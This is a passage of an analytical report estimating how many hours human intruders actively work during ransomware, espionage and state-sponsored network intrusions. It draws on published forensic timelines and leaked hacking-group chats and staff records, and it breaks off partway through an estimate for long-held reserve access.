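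Investigators occasionally report active time themselves. In January 2022, an intruder got into Sitel, a contractor that provided customer support for Okta, which makes software for managing logins. Okta (2022) first described a five-day window in which the intruder had access to Sitel's systems. The final forensic report, which Okta (2022) summarised the following month, found that the intruder had controlled a workstation with access to Okta's resources for 25 consecutive minutes, or about 0.3% of five days. The 25 minutes cover only that workstation, however, and the intruder may have spent more time on other parts of Sitel's network.

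### Work that leaves no trace

Missing records make active time look shorter than it was. The investigators of the Irish attack could report only the earliest evidence they found at each hospital, and "no significant activity" over 36 days doesn't rule out brief visits. In the Lunar Spider case, the operators deleted more than half of the files and tools they had downloaded to the victim's computers. Airbus Protect (2026), the aircraft maker's security arm, describes an intrusion through a remote-access account in which limited logging kept the investigators from proving how the intruder had obtained the password, so the timeline is missing whatever the intruder did to get it.

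Investigators can also overlook intruders' work that the logs recorded. After a break-in at its customer-support system in 2023, Okta (2023) failed to identify suspicious file downloads for 14 days. Its investigators had initially concentrated on access to support cases. Opening a file from within a case created one type of log entry, but the intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which created a different type.

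Reading time is hard to recover from a timeline because an operator who spends 25 minutes studying a list of servers may leave no event until the next action. A 15-minute threshold for gaps between events excludes those 25 minutes from the active time, while a one-hour threshold includes them. The shortest threshold therefore gives the lowest total, but not necessarily the most accurate one. A four-hour threshold can count a meal or a short night's sleep as work.

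Operators do some of their work outside the network, and this counts as labour but not as active time. In the 2025 intrusion with the four password queries, the operator copied the database that holds a Windows network's password data, which allows an attacker to work on the passwords elsewhere. The Lunar Spider operators may have spent days reading the files they took on day 20.

### Software that looks like an operator

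Automated activity, by contrast, can inflate the estimate of active hours. The DFIR Report's summary of the Lunar Spider case says the intruder began exploring the first computer about an hour after entry. The detailed analysis attributes the commands used in that exploration to the malware, and a list stored inside the malware closely matches the commands that ran. The first clear sign of a person is the remote session about five hours later. An analyst who relied on the summary would have counted the automated exploration as operator work.

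Routine network traffic could produce a much larger error. On day four, the operators installed a program that tried to contact their server about every four minutes. If an analyst mistook each attempt for an operator's action, even the 15-minute threshold would join the attempts into one session lasting until the program stopped. If the program had run until the defenders removed the intruders, the calculated active share would be above 90%.

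Mistakes are often the best sign of a live operator, because a script would be less likely to notice one and fix it by trial and error. In the Lunar Spider case, someone forgot to accept a tool's licence terms, corrected the error and tried again. Someone also lost access to the intruders' own notes on the victim's computer and tried several ways to open them. On day 20, the first attempts to start the file transfer failed because of a typing error and an incomplete username, and a corrected settings file appeared three minutes after the first.

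An operator who makes no mistakes is harder to distinguish from a script. The Huntress case is somewhat ambiguous too, because the intruder repeated a very similar routine on both days. Changes of approach within each session suggest that a person was in charge, but a tool may have carried out some of the attempts. If so, two and a quarter hours would overstate the hands-on work.

### How far these cases can be generalised

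Intrusions as long as the Lunar Spider and Irish cases are unusual among ransomware attacks. In Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026), the average time from entry to ransomware was 20 hours in 2025, up from 17 the year before. The DFIR Report's *Confluence Exploit Leads to LockBit Ransomware* (2025) describes an attack that took about two hours and included data theft. An attack that short leaves little time for pauses, so its active share could be close to 100%. The 0.7% from the Lunar Spider case therefore doesn't apply to intrusions of every length.

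Longer intrusions also take a long time for different reasons. In The DFIR Report's *Cobalt Strike and a Pair of SOCKS Lead to LockBit Ransomware* (2025), the ransomware came on the 11th day, and the operators had spent at least some of the time before that repeating work. Their first attempt to copy data out failed, so they switched to another service, and a day later they made a second successful transfer using the original method. In The DFIR Report's *Apache ActiveMQ Exploit Leads to LockBit Ransomware* (2026), the defenders removed the intruder, who broke into the same server again 18 days later and quickly moved on to ransomware using passwords from the first visit. Counting this as one intrusion includes time when the intruder was shut out, while counting it as two makes the second look unusually fast because the earlier work is left out.

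The end of an intrusion can be just as ambiguous. In the 2025 case with the password queries, The DFIR Report dates the ransomware to about 44 hours after entry, but the intruder returned two days later to encrypt another part of the network. Including the return roughly doubles the elapsed time but probably adds little active time.

The published cases are not a random sample either. The DFIR Report reserves more than 20 case reports a year for paying customers and turns some cases, including the Lunar Spider intrusion, into training exercises. Cases with good logs and varied techniques presumably suit both purposes better, which would favour intrusions with more hands-on work than usual. Every case in the table was discovered, and none is a known espionage operation, so they are a poor guide to spies who stay hidden for years.

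Two long cases could both have low active shares by chance. If half of all months-long intrusions had an active share above 16%, the upper limit for the Irish attack, two cases picked at random would still both fall below that level one time in four. The cases therefore better support the claim that a two-month intrusion can involve very little hands-on work than the claim that most do.

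## Working time in leaked playbooks, chats and staff records

Investigators can time only the work that leaves traces in a victim's network. Records leaked from hacking groups cover some of the rest, including work on other victims and work done outside any victim's network. Playbooks, which are written guides for operators, list tasks in order but seldom include how long each one takes. Chats reveal shifts, queues and delays. Staff records give hours, but usually as a person's monthly total rather than the time spent on a single intrusion.

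### Where the records come from

The first leak from the Conti ransomware group, which attacked Ireland's health service in 2021, was its playbook. Redscan's *Key Insights from the Conti Ransomware Playbook Leak* reports that a recruit who felt underpaid posted the files on a criminal forum on 5 August 2021. Kingsbury (2021), in *Conti Affiliate Leaks the Attack Playbook of the Ransomware Gang*, gives the size of the archive as 113 megabytes. Cisco Talos, a threat-research group that translated the documents into English, reports that the leaker later claimed to have held back Conti's more private material, so the playbook is probably incomplete.

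Conti's chats leaked half a year later. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) reports that someone described as a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing them on 27 February 2022, two days after Conti declared support for the Russian government. The number of messages depends on which batches are included. ReliaQuest's *Five things we learned from the Conti chat logs* covers 60,694 messages sent from 21 January 2021 onwards, while Trellix's *Conti Leaks* covers about 200,000 from 2020 to 2022, including those of TrickBot, a closely linked malware operation. Some messages are missing, others are encrypted, and Check Point Research found that automatic translation often failed on the Russian slang.

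Someone leaked the chats of Black Basta, another ransomware group, on 11 February 2025, claiming to be retaliating for attacks on Russian banks. Nobody knew whether the leaker was an insider, according to TechSpot's *Black Basta ransomware group secrets exposed*. The leak contains nearly 200,000 messages sent between 18 September 2023 and 28 September 2024, according to eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*. The Record reports that several people behind Black Basta had belonged to the network that ran Conti, so habits the two groups share are weaker evidence about ransomware crews in general than they first appear.

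The LockBit leak is a database from the website where LockBit's affiliates prepared ransomware and negotiated with victims. Someone hacked the site on 7 May 2025, according to the security company Forescout. The data run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. Trellix at first doubted the data's integrity because the tables lacked the usual links to one another, but found them informative after studying them more closely. The data cover a narrow part of LockBit's business. Searchlight Cyber, a company that monitors criminal sites, found that the affiliates belonged to a lower-tier programme called "Lite". Oosthoek and McCoy add that the leak came a year after the second phase of a police operation against LockBit, so the database describes lower-tier affiliates of a weakened group.

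The richest staff records come from Charming Kitten, an espionage group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its files appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2025. Iran International reported in *Charming Kitten exposed* that it could not immediately establish who had posted them. The security company CloudSEK has high confidence that the leak is authentic, though it has not verified every part of the collection. It cites Iranian calendar dates, Bitcoin payments that match public transaction records, and program code that matches an earlier analysis of the group's malware.

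### What the playbook leaves out

The Conti playbook covers reconnaissance and the search for administrators' accounts, among other tasks. Cisco Talos judged it thorough enough for people with little experience to break into a large company's network. The playbook also mentions team leads and group discussions, so its readers were not expected to work alone.

A manual like this probably reduces the labour per victim, because many operators reuse steps that somebody worked out once. But the written steps may not match the work in a real attack. For one routine step, operators following the playbook change a setting by hand, whereas Cisco Talos's incident responders usually see attackers run a script, which is faster. Assigning minutes to each instruction could therefore overstate the hands-on time. It could equally understate it, because a manual leaves out most of the time operators lose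 to failed attempts and unfamiliar networks.

### Office hours and on-call hours

Conti gave its staff something close to ordinary jobs. Trellix found working hours of 10:00 to 18:00 Moscow time, five days a week. Callers, whose work included phoning victims, worked from 18:00 to 2:00 to match the Western working day. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), journalist Brian Krebs's site, reports that Conti staggered its employees' five-day weeks so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or answer a victim. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A group can therefore be active around the clock without any member working unusual hours, if members can hand work over to each other.

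The message counts partly fit this picture. ReliaQuest found that weekend traffic was a fifth of the weekday level and that most messages came between 12:00 and 18:00, in an unknown time zone. If the server used Moscow time, that peak falls within the office hours Trellix found. If it used UTC, the peak was 15:00 to 21:00 in Moscow, which is closer to the eight-hour shift, ending at 20:00 or 21:00, that one manager set for a malware tester.

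But the weekly rhythm in ReliaQuest's data is largely that of managers and other heavy users of the chat. The busiest 10% of users sent 80% of the messages, and a single account, apparently the boss's, sent more than 8,000. Check Point Research found a different pattern among Conti's offensive team, who worked inside victims' networks. They were constantly on call, and a free Saturday and Sunday was a cause for celebration. Over the New Year they had to be ready to work, while other staff were effectively on holiday.

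The office hours are therefore least reliable for the people whose hours matter most here. On-call hours don't measure active time either, since an operator may wait all weekend for a message that never comes. KrebsOnSecurity also found employees complaining about working for days without sleep or breaks. These complaints show that some weeks were far longer than 40 hours, but not how many weeks were.

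Charts by the security company Flare, which appear on breached.company (2025), show dips in Black Basta's message traffic in January and in summer, when Russians take holidays. The summer dip may partly reflect missing data, because several members fell silent around the end of June 2024 and Flare found no reason for this in the conversations. The leak averages about 530 messages a day, compared with about 150 in ReliaQuest's Conti data. These figures depend on which servers leaked and how much people liked to chat, so the difference doesn't show that Black Basta worked more than three times as hard.

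Academic research has so far added little on working time. *Money Over Morals* (2023) uses the Conti chats to study the group's roles, recruitment and finances. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026) notes that earlier Conti studies mostly pooled the messages to map the organisation, and aims to analyse the timing of the messages instead.

### Specialists, hand-offs and several victims at once

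Most of Conti's staff didn't need to enter a victim's network to do their jobs. Programmers wrote the malware, testers checked it every four hours or so, and administrators maintained the servers. The offensive team expanded initial access into control of the network. Other specialists researched the victim's revenue to set the ransom, and negotiators tried to collect it. KrebsOnSecurity found that Conti had 62 employees on 18 July 2021, most of them low-level programmers and testers, and 87 on its payroll twelve days later.

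Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025) notes that Conti's leaked chats showed a more complex arrangement than many analysts had assumed. They had thought Conti merely supplied software to outside affiliates. LockBit was closer to that model. Its affiliates did the work from break-in to extortion, as Forescout describes, so the leaked database doesn't record most of their hours.

A ransomware group can operate without separate departments like Conti's, so the number of people behind an intrusion depends heavily on how the group organises itself. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* analyses a leak that exposed nine accounts from a group called The Gentlemen. The group's administrator acknowledged the breach on 4 May 2026. The administrator built the ransomware, ran the servers and managed the payouts, work that Conti had spread over several teams. The group still collected $190,000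 from one victim.

Conti's division of labour also caused delays. Several times a week, someone in the chats asked for money to pay overdue bills for servers and other services. In September 2020, the group forgot to renew an internet domain and probably lost control of infected computers as a result. In August 2021, a manager complained that victims sometimes waited half a day for an answer, which made the affiliates nervous.

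All these groups handled many victims, but the number per operator is hard to establish. Trellix identified 103 potential Conti victims in the chats. One manager reported infecting more than 30 military companies. Black Basta's members kept a shared spreadsheet of targets, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*. A long list could mean that each operator worked on several networks in the same week, or that operators left most of the targets untouched.

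The LockBit data look more promising because they link users to victims. Security Blue Team's *Understanding the LockBit Ransomware Breach* counts 75 users and more than 630 domain names in the records of ransomware builds, the copies of the program that affiliates generated for particular victims. That is about eight domains per user in 19 weeks, but many of the domains were tests rather than real victims, and the average includes any users who attacked nobody. *Inside LockBit* (2025) examines 51 negotiation chats and finds that affiliates treated victims in much the same way. A fixed routine makes it easier for one person to negotiate with several victims at once, though the chats alone don't show how many people did this.

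### From access to attack

The leaks' weakest evidence is on how long an intrusion took from entry to attack. In one Conti chat, a manager told a colleague that the group had worked on Academi, an American military contractor, "for almost a year". Trellix places the infection of Academi and several affiliated companies around mid-July 2020. The manager could have meant steady work or occasional attempts, and the period may include time before the group got in.

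Other Conti attacks were much faster. Forescout's *Analysis of Conti Leaks* cites a 2021 case report by The DFIR Report in which Conti ransomware followed within 32 hours, whereas the intruders were in the Irish health service's network for 57 days. Because the attacks varied this much in length, we can't infer how long a particular one lasted from the group's office hours.

The best figure for Black Basta comes from incident responders rather than the leaked chats. Kroll's *Black Basta* reports that the group usually spends two to three days in a network, sometimes after a much longer dormant period that may indicate that access was sold. In that time, an operator working normal hours would have perhaps 16 to 24 hours for the attack, while a team working in shifts could use up to 72.

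The dates in the LockBit data begin too late to show how long a whole intrusion took, because an affiliate can break into a network weeks before generating the ransomware for it. In one negotiation, an affiliate said it had moved to LockBit after another group, RansomHub, closed, and had brought existing victims along. For those companies, the first LockBit record may date from after the intrusion was over.

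### Timesheets from a state-linked group

Charming Kitten's files contain actual hours. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025) describes monthly reports in which operators listed their hours and completed tasks for supervisors to review. CloudSEK extracted the following totals:

| Role | Period | Recorded hours |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester, websites and modems | January to February 2024 | 44 a month |
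| Penetration tester, web applications | December 2023 to January 2024 | 55 a month |
| Specialist in network equipment | January to February 2024 | 150 a month |
| Manager of social-engineering campaigns | July to October 2024 | At least 150 a month, from 180 hours of attendance |
| Malware developer | July to September 2024 | At least 26 in total, from partial records |
| Three technical operators | Not given | At least 164, 165 and 202 a month |

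The three technical operators worked full-time, one with considerable overtime. The two penetration testers recorded only about a quarter to a third of a full-time month. They may have worked part-time, or their reports may cover only certain projects.

None of these totals is the active time of an intrusion. The tester with 44 hours worked on at least two Israeli websites and on a mass attack against more than 580 modems. The campaign manager spent the time on tasks such as setting up a fake car shop, buying SIM cards, opening advertising accounts and preparing over 120 social media posts. Almost none of this labour would appear in a timeline of a victim's network. The manager's total also includes 30 hours of attendance, a sixth of the record, that did not count as operational work, so attendance alone would overstate even the labour.

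Administration also took labour. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) describes a purchasing ledger with about 170 entries and a list of 55 payments for servers and other services between October 2023 and December 2024. Someone had to request, approve and pay for these, but the records don't show how long that took.

DomainTools also matches the building's entry and exit logs to the times of phishing campaigns and attacks on email servers. If the match is correct, it would be unusually good evidence of supervised shifts. Some caution is needed because DomainTools dates a series of daily reports from the Iranian year 1403 to the middle of 2022. That year began in March 2024, and CloudSEK dates the reports to July to October 2024. Anyone using the match to reconstruct working hours should first check each log's calendar year.

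The files also describe long intrusions, including one against a Jordanian legal-services company in which the operators kept access for months or years and took at least 74 gigabytes of data. But CloudSEK gives no hours for that operation, and the people whose hours were recorded were working on other things. Even an operator who spent an entire 202-hour working month inside one network would be active for only 28% of that month.

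### An attacker's own computer

In July 2025, someone with a history of attacks signed up for a trial of Huntress's security software and installed it on their work computer. Huntress's *How an Attacker's Blunder Gave Us a Rare Look* follows the person's activities over three months, mostly through browser history. Its count of hours per day covers 42 days, from 29 May to 9 July. The attacker worked on almost all of those days, often for 12 to 14 hours, but on several for only one or two.

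Much of this work took place outside any victim's network. The attacker researched banks and their employees, translated messages, read about earlier breaches, tried out security products and learned to automate parts of the work. On 9 July, Huntress also watched the attacker's computer live for 84 minutes before removing its software, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside a Threat Actor's Typical Day*. The attacker opened stolen login data for two people, struggled with a tool, searched for help and found a researcher's article that led to another program. The attempts against particular victims also included a good deal of reading.

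The long days may be less intense than they sound. Browser history records page visits, so one visit an hour would make a day look full if the analysts counted every hour with an entry. Huntress also suspected, without solid evidence, that several people shared the computer. Two people working consecutive seven-hour shifts would leave the same 14-hour trail as one person who hardly stopped. The total labour would be about the same, but neither would have had to concentrate for 14 hours.

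Huntress linked the attacker's main infrastructure to the compromise of 2,471 user accounts in about two weeks. One person doing all of this in fourteen-hour days would have averaged less than five minutes per account, though other people or automated tools may well have done much of it. On 20 other compromised accounts, the attacker only renewed access. An attacker can therefore have many victims and spend very little time on most of them.

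### Hours per operator and hours per victim

An operator who divides a full working week among several victims spends little time on each. If the operator works H hours a week on n victims and spends a fraction f of that time on hands-on activity in their networks, each victim accounts for an average of H / n hours of labour a week, of which f × H / n hours are active time.

Take one person who works 50 hours a week on five victims for eight weeks, with 40% of the work inside the networks:

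| Measure | Per week | Over eight weeks | Share of the 1,344 elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's total work | 50 hours | 400 hours | 30% |
| Work per victim | 10 hours | 80 hours | 6% |
| Active time per victim | 4 hours | 32 hours | 2.4% |

The 40% is an assumption, since none of the leaks gives a reliable figure. The operator is overworked by ordinary standards, yet is inactive in each network for almost 98% of the two months. An investigator who saw only one network could easily conclude that the operator had little to do.

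The even split is also a simplification, since the same person could spend 40 hours a week on the most valuable victim and 2.5 on each of the other four. If three of the five attacks fail, the operator has worked 25 hours a week for each success, although each victim still received ten. If two operators each spend four hours a week in the same network at different times, the victim's active time doubles to eight hours without lengthening either operator's week.

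Conti's payroll allows a rough estimate of the hours a whole organisation worked per attack. At 40 hours a week, the 87 employees of July 2021 would have worked 3,480 hours. ReliaQuest puts Conti's average at around 45 attacks a week, which gives about 77 person-hours per attack. Check Point Research counts at least 700 large corporate victims since the group emerged in 2020. Over about 20 months, that is eight a week, or roughly 430 person-hours per victim. The two estimates probably differ partly because the companies counted different things as an attack or a victim.

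Both estimates apply one day's headcount to the whole period and leave out affiliates who weren't on the payroll. They also include programming and administration that served all victims, so neither measures the extra labour that one more victim would have required. Still, an average of 430 person-hours is about two and a half months of full-time work for one person, while Conti could complete an attack in 32 hours.

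## What fills the time between active sessions

Intruders may be inactive during an intrusion because the access is up for sale, a large file transfer is running, or they are waiting for nightfall or an international crisis. Some of these waits need no attention or only a timer to end them, others need an occasional check that everything still works, and the most demanding need someone to keep deciding whether to act. Logs can show when activity stopped but rarely why, so investigators usually have to infer the reason.

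### Access waiting for a buyer or a free operator

Cisco Talos' *Introducing ToyMaker, an initial access broker* describes a 2023 intrusion at a critical-infrastructure company that passed from a broker, which Cisco Talos calls ToyMaker, to the Cactus ransomware group:

| Time | Who was active | Recorded work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | ToyMaker | Explored the first machines and stole passwords |
| Day 2 | ToyMaker | Installed a backdoor |
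| About three weeks | Nobody | None |
| Cactus day 0 | Cactus | Listed the network's computers |
| Cactus days 2 and 3 | Cactus | Looked through servers and files, and spread to more machines |
| Cactus day 4 | Cactus | Packed sensitive data into archives |
| Cactus day 8 | Cactus | Installed remote-control software |
| Cactus day 12 | Cactus | Prepared to deploy ransomware |

The intrusion lasted about 35 days, with recorded work on eight of them. The lull between the two groups of active days makes up 60% of the elapsed time. Without it, the same steps would have fit into about two weeks.

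Those three weeks required almost no attention. Cactus logged in with passwords that ToyMaker had stolen, and nobody had to do anything in the network to keep them valid. Cactus then explored the network for itself and used its own malware instead of ToyMaker's backdoor, so nobody had to retain much knowledge during the wait. Cisco Talos has medium confidence that ToyMaker is a broker but doesn't explain the delay. ToyMaker may have needed the time to find a buyer, or Cactus may have had the passwords for weeks but no operator free to use them.

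Most hand-offs are much faster. Mandiant found that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The share of its investigations involving a hand-off rose from 4% to 9% over the same period, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

The hand-off time fell because the groups changed how they cooperate. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes brokers who work directly with a second group and install that group's malware during the initial infection, instead of selling access on a criminal market. The second group then has access almost immediately, and the broker doesn't have to look for a buyer.

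However, Mandiant measures only until the second group has access, which may be well before anyone in that group starts work. The wait for a free operator can therefore be longer than the wait for a buyer. In a 2025 case that Help Net Security recounts, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest live activity, nearly 200 times the median hand-off of 22 seconds. Some sales may also have been very slow, since half of the hand-offs took longer than the median.

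### Waiting for a user or an event

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through Safe{Wallet}, an outside service Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's finding that the intruders first broke into a developer's laptop on 4 February. They then used the developer's active login sessions to enter Safe's cloud account.

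The intruders in the Bybit theft relied on a developer's sessions, which restricted when they could work. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they kept to the developer's normal working hours. If the developer worked eight hours every weekday, the intruders had at most 96 hours in the cloud account from 4 to 19 February, about a quarter of that period. They would have had to be inactive for the rest, even with operators available around the clock.

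*Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security company Elastic, places the intruders' change from exploring to preparing the theft on 17 February. An archived copy of Safe{Wallet}'s website shows that they had planted their code there by 19 February. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the website worked normally until Bybit was about to move cryptocurrency out of its cold wallet, which it kept offline. Bybit made such a transfer on 21 February, and the code redirected it.

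For those last two days, the intruders had to wait for a decision by Bybit's staff, which they could not speed up. Software monitored for it, so the wait needed little human attention. Someone was probably still checking, because a later archived copy no longer contained the code, and Elastic concludes that the attackers removed it by hand after the theft.

Spies can also wait for users. Mandiant describes groups that take over network devices and capture passwords as they pass through. The intruders have to wait until an employee logs in, but software can collect the passwords in the meantime. They are less bound to wait than the attackers at Bybit were, because they may have another way to get a password.

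### Long data transfers

The length of a file transfer depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection. For V gigabytes at a steady r megabits per second, the time in hours is

t = 8,000 × V / (3,600 × r)

Charming Kitten took 74 gigabytes from a Jordanian legal-services company. Transferring that much data would take about eight hours at 20 megabits per second and more than three days at 2 megabits per second. A documented transfer in the Lunar Spider intrusion took nearly ten hours, close to the shorter estimate.

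Transfers need occasional checks because they can fail, as the first attempts did in the Lunar Spider case and in one of the LockBit cases. But an operator who checks for a minute every two hours spends only five minutes on a ten-hour transfer. The operator can use the rest of the time for other work, in the same network or elsewhere, so a transfer doesn't necessarily create a gap between sessions.

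Investigators often can't tell how much of the idle time was spent transferring data. Cactus packed its data on day 4 and took its next recorded step on day 8. A slow transfer could have filled some of that gap, but Cisco Talos gives no duration. Sophos confirmed data theft in about half of its ransomware cases and suspected it in another 4%. Missing firewall records caused much of the uncertainty. Investigators who can't establish whether data left the network are unlikely to know how long a transfer took.

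An attacker can shorten a transfer by taking less data, but must still take enough to serve the purpose of the theft. The victim's connection may also limit the transfer speed in a way the attacker can't change.

### Nights and weekends

In Sophos's 2025 cases, 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts took place outside the victim's business hours. Random timing alone would put about 70% of each outside those hours, because Sophos defines business hours as 8:00 to 18:00 from Monday to Friday, which is 50 of the week's 168 hours.

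A comparison of hourly rates takes this into account:

- ransomware: (88.1 / 118) / (11.9 / 50) = about 3.1
- data theft: (78.85 / 118) / (21.15 / 50) = about 1.6

Attackers were about three times as likely to deploy ransomware in a given hour outside business hours as in one during them. The preference for off-hours is much weaker for data theft, perhaps because a file transfer is less conspicuous than a network of encrypted computers.

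Sophos found ransomware deployments spread almost evenly over the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, which gives little support to the idea that attackers wait for the weekend. Waiting for the evening takes far less time. If a crew is ready to deploy at a random moment in the week, there is a 30% chance that the moment falls within business hours, with an average of five hours left until 18:00, so the expected wait is 1.5 hours. Waiting for the period from Friday evening to Monday morning would take an average of 33 hours. Night-time deployment may therefore explain a few hours of inactivity in a two-month intrusion, but it can't explain a month of it.

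Time zones may also explain some of the apparent waiting. Conti's office hours of 10:00 to 18:00 in Moscow correspond to 3:00 to 11:00 in New York in summer. An operator who kept those hours would do most of the day's work before a New York office opened, without waiting for anything. Time zones are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Of the 321 attacks from 2023 to 2025 whose starting time Sophos could establish, 37% started between 23:00 and 3:00 local time, which is 17% of the day. In New York, those hours come just before the Moscow working day begins.

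The attack on Ireland's health service shows how hard it is to identify a deliberate wait. The attacker was still browsing and packing files on Thursday, and the ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. on Friday. The attacker may have waited until the staff had gone home, or may have finished preparing only then.

This kind of wait ends once enough time has passed, although a careful operator might check for a reaction from the defenders before going ahead. The attacker could also skip the wait and accept a greater risk that someone at work would interrupt the attack.

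### Planned dormancy

The SolarWinds campaign combined several kinds of delay. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software, and hid a backdoor called SUNBURST in the software's updates. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. The intruders altered the October 2019 release to test whether they could insert code, and releases contained the backdoor from 20 February 2020. They removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems that June, and the company learned of the attack on 12 December.

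Official sources give different start dates for the SolarWinds campaign. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also began its account in September 2019 in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). GAO (2022) dated the first breach to as early as January 2019. The earlier date lengthens the campaign from about 15 months to 23 but adds no recorded work in the extra eight months.

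In the customers' networks, the first delay lasted until the update was installed. A GAO official told Federal News Network that the code lay dormant until agencies installed it. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) reports that a timer then kept the backdoor inactive for 12 to 14 days, with the exact length chosen at random. After that, the backdoor contacted the attackers' server at irregular intervals and did little else until it received an instruction to become active or shut down permanently.

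The last delay came from work that required human judgement but took place outside the victims' networks. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that the attackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools for them, and that hands-on work most likely began in May 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers had received the compromised update. Looking at each one for a minute would have taken one person about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. Software could presumably rule out many of them, but the attackers may still have been very busy during weeks when every victim's network was quiet.

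The attackers had little interest in most of those customers. GAO reports that they went on to exploit only a smaller group of valuable targets. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* also notes that some organisations with the backdoor saw no further action. In such a network, the backdoor could remain for months with no active operator time. An average over all the infected customers would be a poor measure of the effort the attackers put into the ones they wanted.

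The attackers could have left out the two-week timer, since nothing about the target required it. Eckels and colleagues believe the checks the backdoor ran before starting, including the timer, helped it escape detection for seven months. If so, two idle weeks at the beginning may have given the attackers a good deal of working time later.

### Access held for a crisis

The longest waits come from intruders who want to be able to act later. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), issued with the National Security Agency and the FBI, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. There are signs that it kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt these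 services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

Once Volt Typhoon had working accounts in a network, it did little there except learn more about the network, but it kept coming back. It probably copied one organisation's database of accounts and passwords from three servers over four years, and it copied another's twice in nine months. At a water utility, it moved to four servers in nine months. It also returned to one administrator's browser data after about four months.

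These visits imply that the operators were active for very little of the intrusion. Even if each of the three thefts in four years had taken a full eight-hour day, the total would be 24 hours, or less than 0.1% of the elapsed time. Other visits would raise the figure, and some probably left no record because Volt Typhoon deleted logs. The group also chose to restrict some of its own activity. CISA suspects that it sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours, whereas ransomware attacks usually happen outside those hours.

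During this kind of wait, intruders must keep making decisions, though they don't have to work continuously. Passwords change and companies replace equipment, so someone has to decide when to renew the access and whether the information about the network is still correct. CISA describes the group as devoting "ongoing resources" to both. Checking too often is risky because, as Recorded Future points out, each visit can expose the intruder. If every visit carried an independent 1% chance of detection, the probability of remaining unnoticed after n visits would be 0.99ⁿ. Over five years, the chance of remaining unnoticed would be 55% with monthly visits and 90% with two visits a year. However, intruders who visit only twice a year may discover that they lost their access months ago.

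Recorded Future also links the length of the wait to the intrusion's purpose. Access meant for a future war has to last until the war, so Volt Typhoon couldn't shorten its wait for a crisis by working faster. Political espionage benefits from a long stay because there is always more to collect. Industrial spies have more reason to hurry, since a stolen design is worth most when it's new.

### Which waits an attacker could drop

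| Reason for waiting | Attention needed | Could the attacker drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| No buyer yet | None in the network | Yes, by arranging the hand-off in advance |
| No free operator | None until someone takes over | Yes, with more staff or automation |
| A user's login or transaction | Software to watch for it, with occasional checks | Only if another route exists |
| Data transfer | Occasional checks | Partly, by taking less data |
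| Night or weekend | A timer | Yes, at a greater risk of interruption |
| Planned dormancy | A timer, sometimes followed by a decision | Yes, at a greater risk of discovery |
| A future crisis | Continuing judgement | No, unless the goal changes |

Removing one wait doesn't always shorten the intrusion, because waits can overlap. Suppose a crew starts a ten-hour data transfer at 14:00 and plans to deploy ransomware when the transfer finishes, but not before 18:00 because it prefers to work in the evening. The transfer ends at midnight, so giving up that preference would save no time. Halving the data would save five hours.

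Where a hand-off caused the delay, eliminating the wait could shorten the intrusion considerably. In the Irish case, 36 of the 57 days passed without significant activity. The reason is uncertain, but if the gap was a wait for a buyer or an operator, an immediate hand-off could have reduced the intrusion to about 21 days. The estimated 10 to 109 hours of active time would be unchanged, but their share of the elapsed time would rise from 0.7–8% to 2–22%.

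## Working hours by type of campaign

How long intruders work and how long they wait both depend largely on their goal. The estimates below cover four types of campaign separately: ransomware, access held in reserve for a future crisis, continuing espionage, and sabotage of industrial systems.

Each estimate has a low and a high value, which mark out a plausible range and are not statistical confidence limits. Two assumptions run through all of them:

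- Gaining control of a network takes 10 to 109 hours of active time. This is the range estimated for the attack on Ireland's health service. It also covers the data theft and encryption there, so the upper end is probably generous.
- A full-time job is 40 hours a week, so one person can put 40 × d / 7 hours into a campaign that lasts d days.

### Ransomware

The Irish attack can serve as the model for a two-month ransomware intrusion. It lasted 57 days, and its operators were active for an estimated 0.7% to 8% of that time.

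For labour, Conti's payroll gave rough averages of 77 person-hours per attack and 430 per victim. The low estimate is 77 and assumes that the payroll includes everyone involved. The high estimate assumes that two affiliates from outside the payroll worked side by side for the whole of the active time:

430 + 2 × 109 = 648 person-hours

One person working full-time for 57 days would put in 326 hours, so even the high estimate is equivalent to only two full-time staff.

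Most ransomware attacks are much faster than this and probably have higher active shares.

### Access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that kept its access to some American networks for at least five years, is the obvious model here. Five years is 43,800 hours. The low estimate assumes two one-hour visits a year after the intruders gain control, and the high estimate assumes a full eight-hour day every month:

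- low: 10 + (5 × 2 × 1) = 20 hours, or 0.05% of the elapsed time
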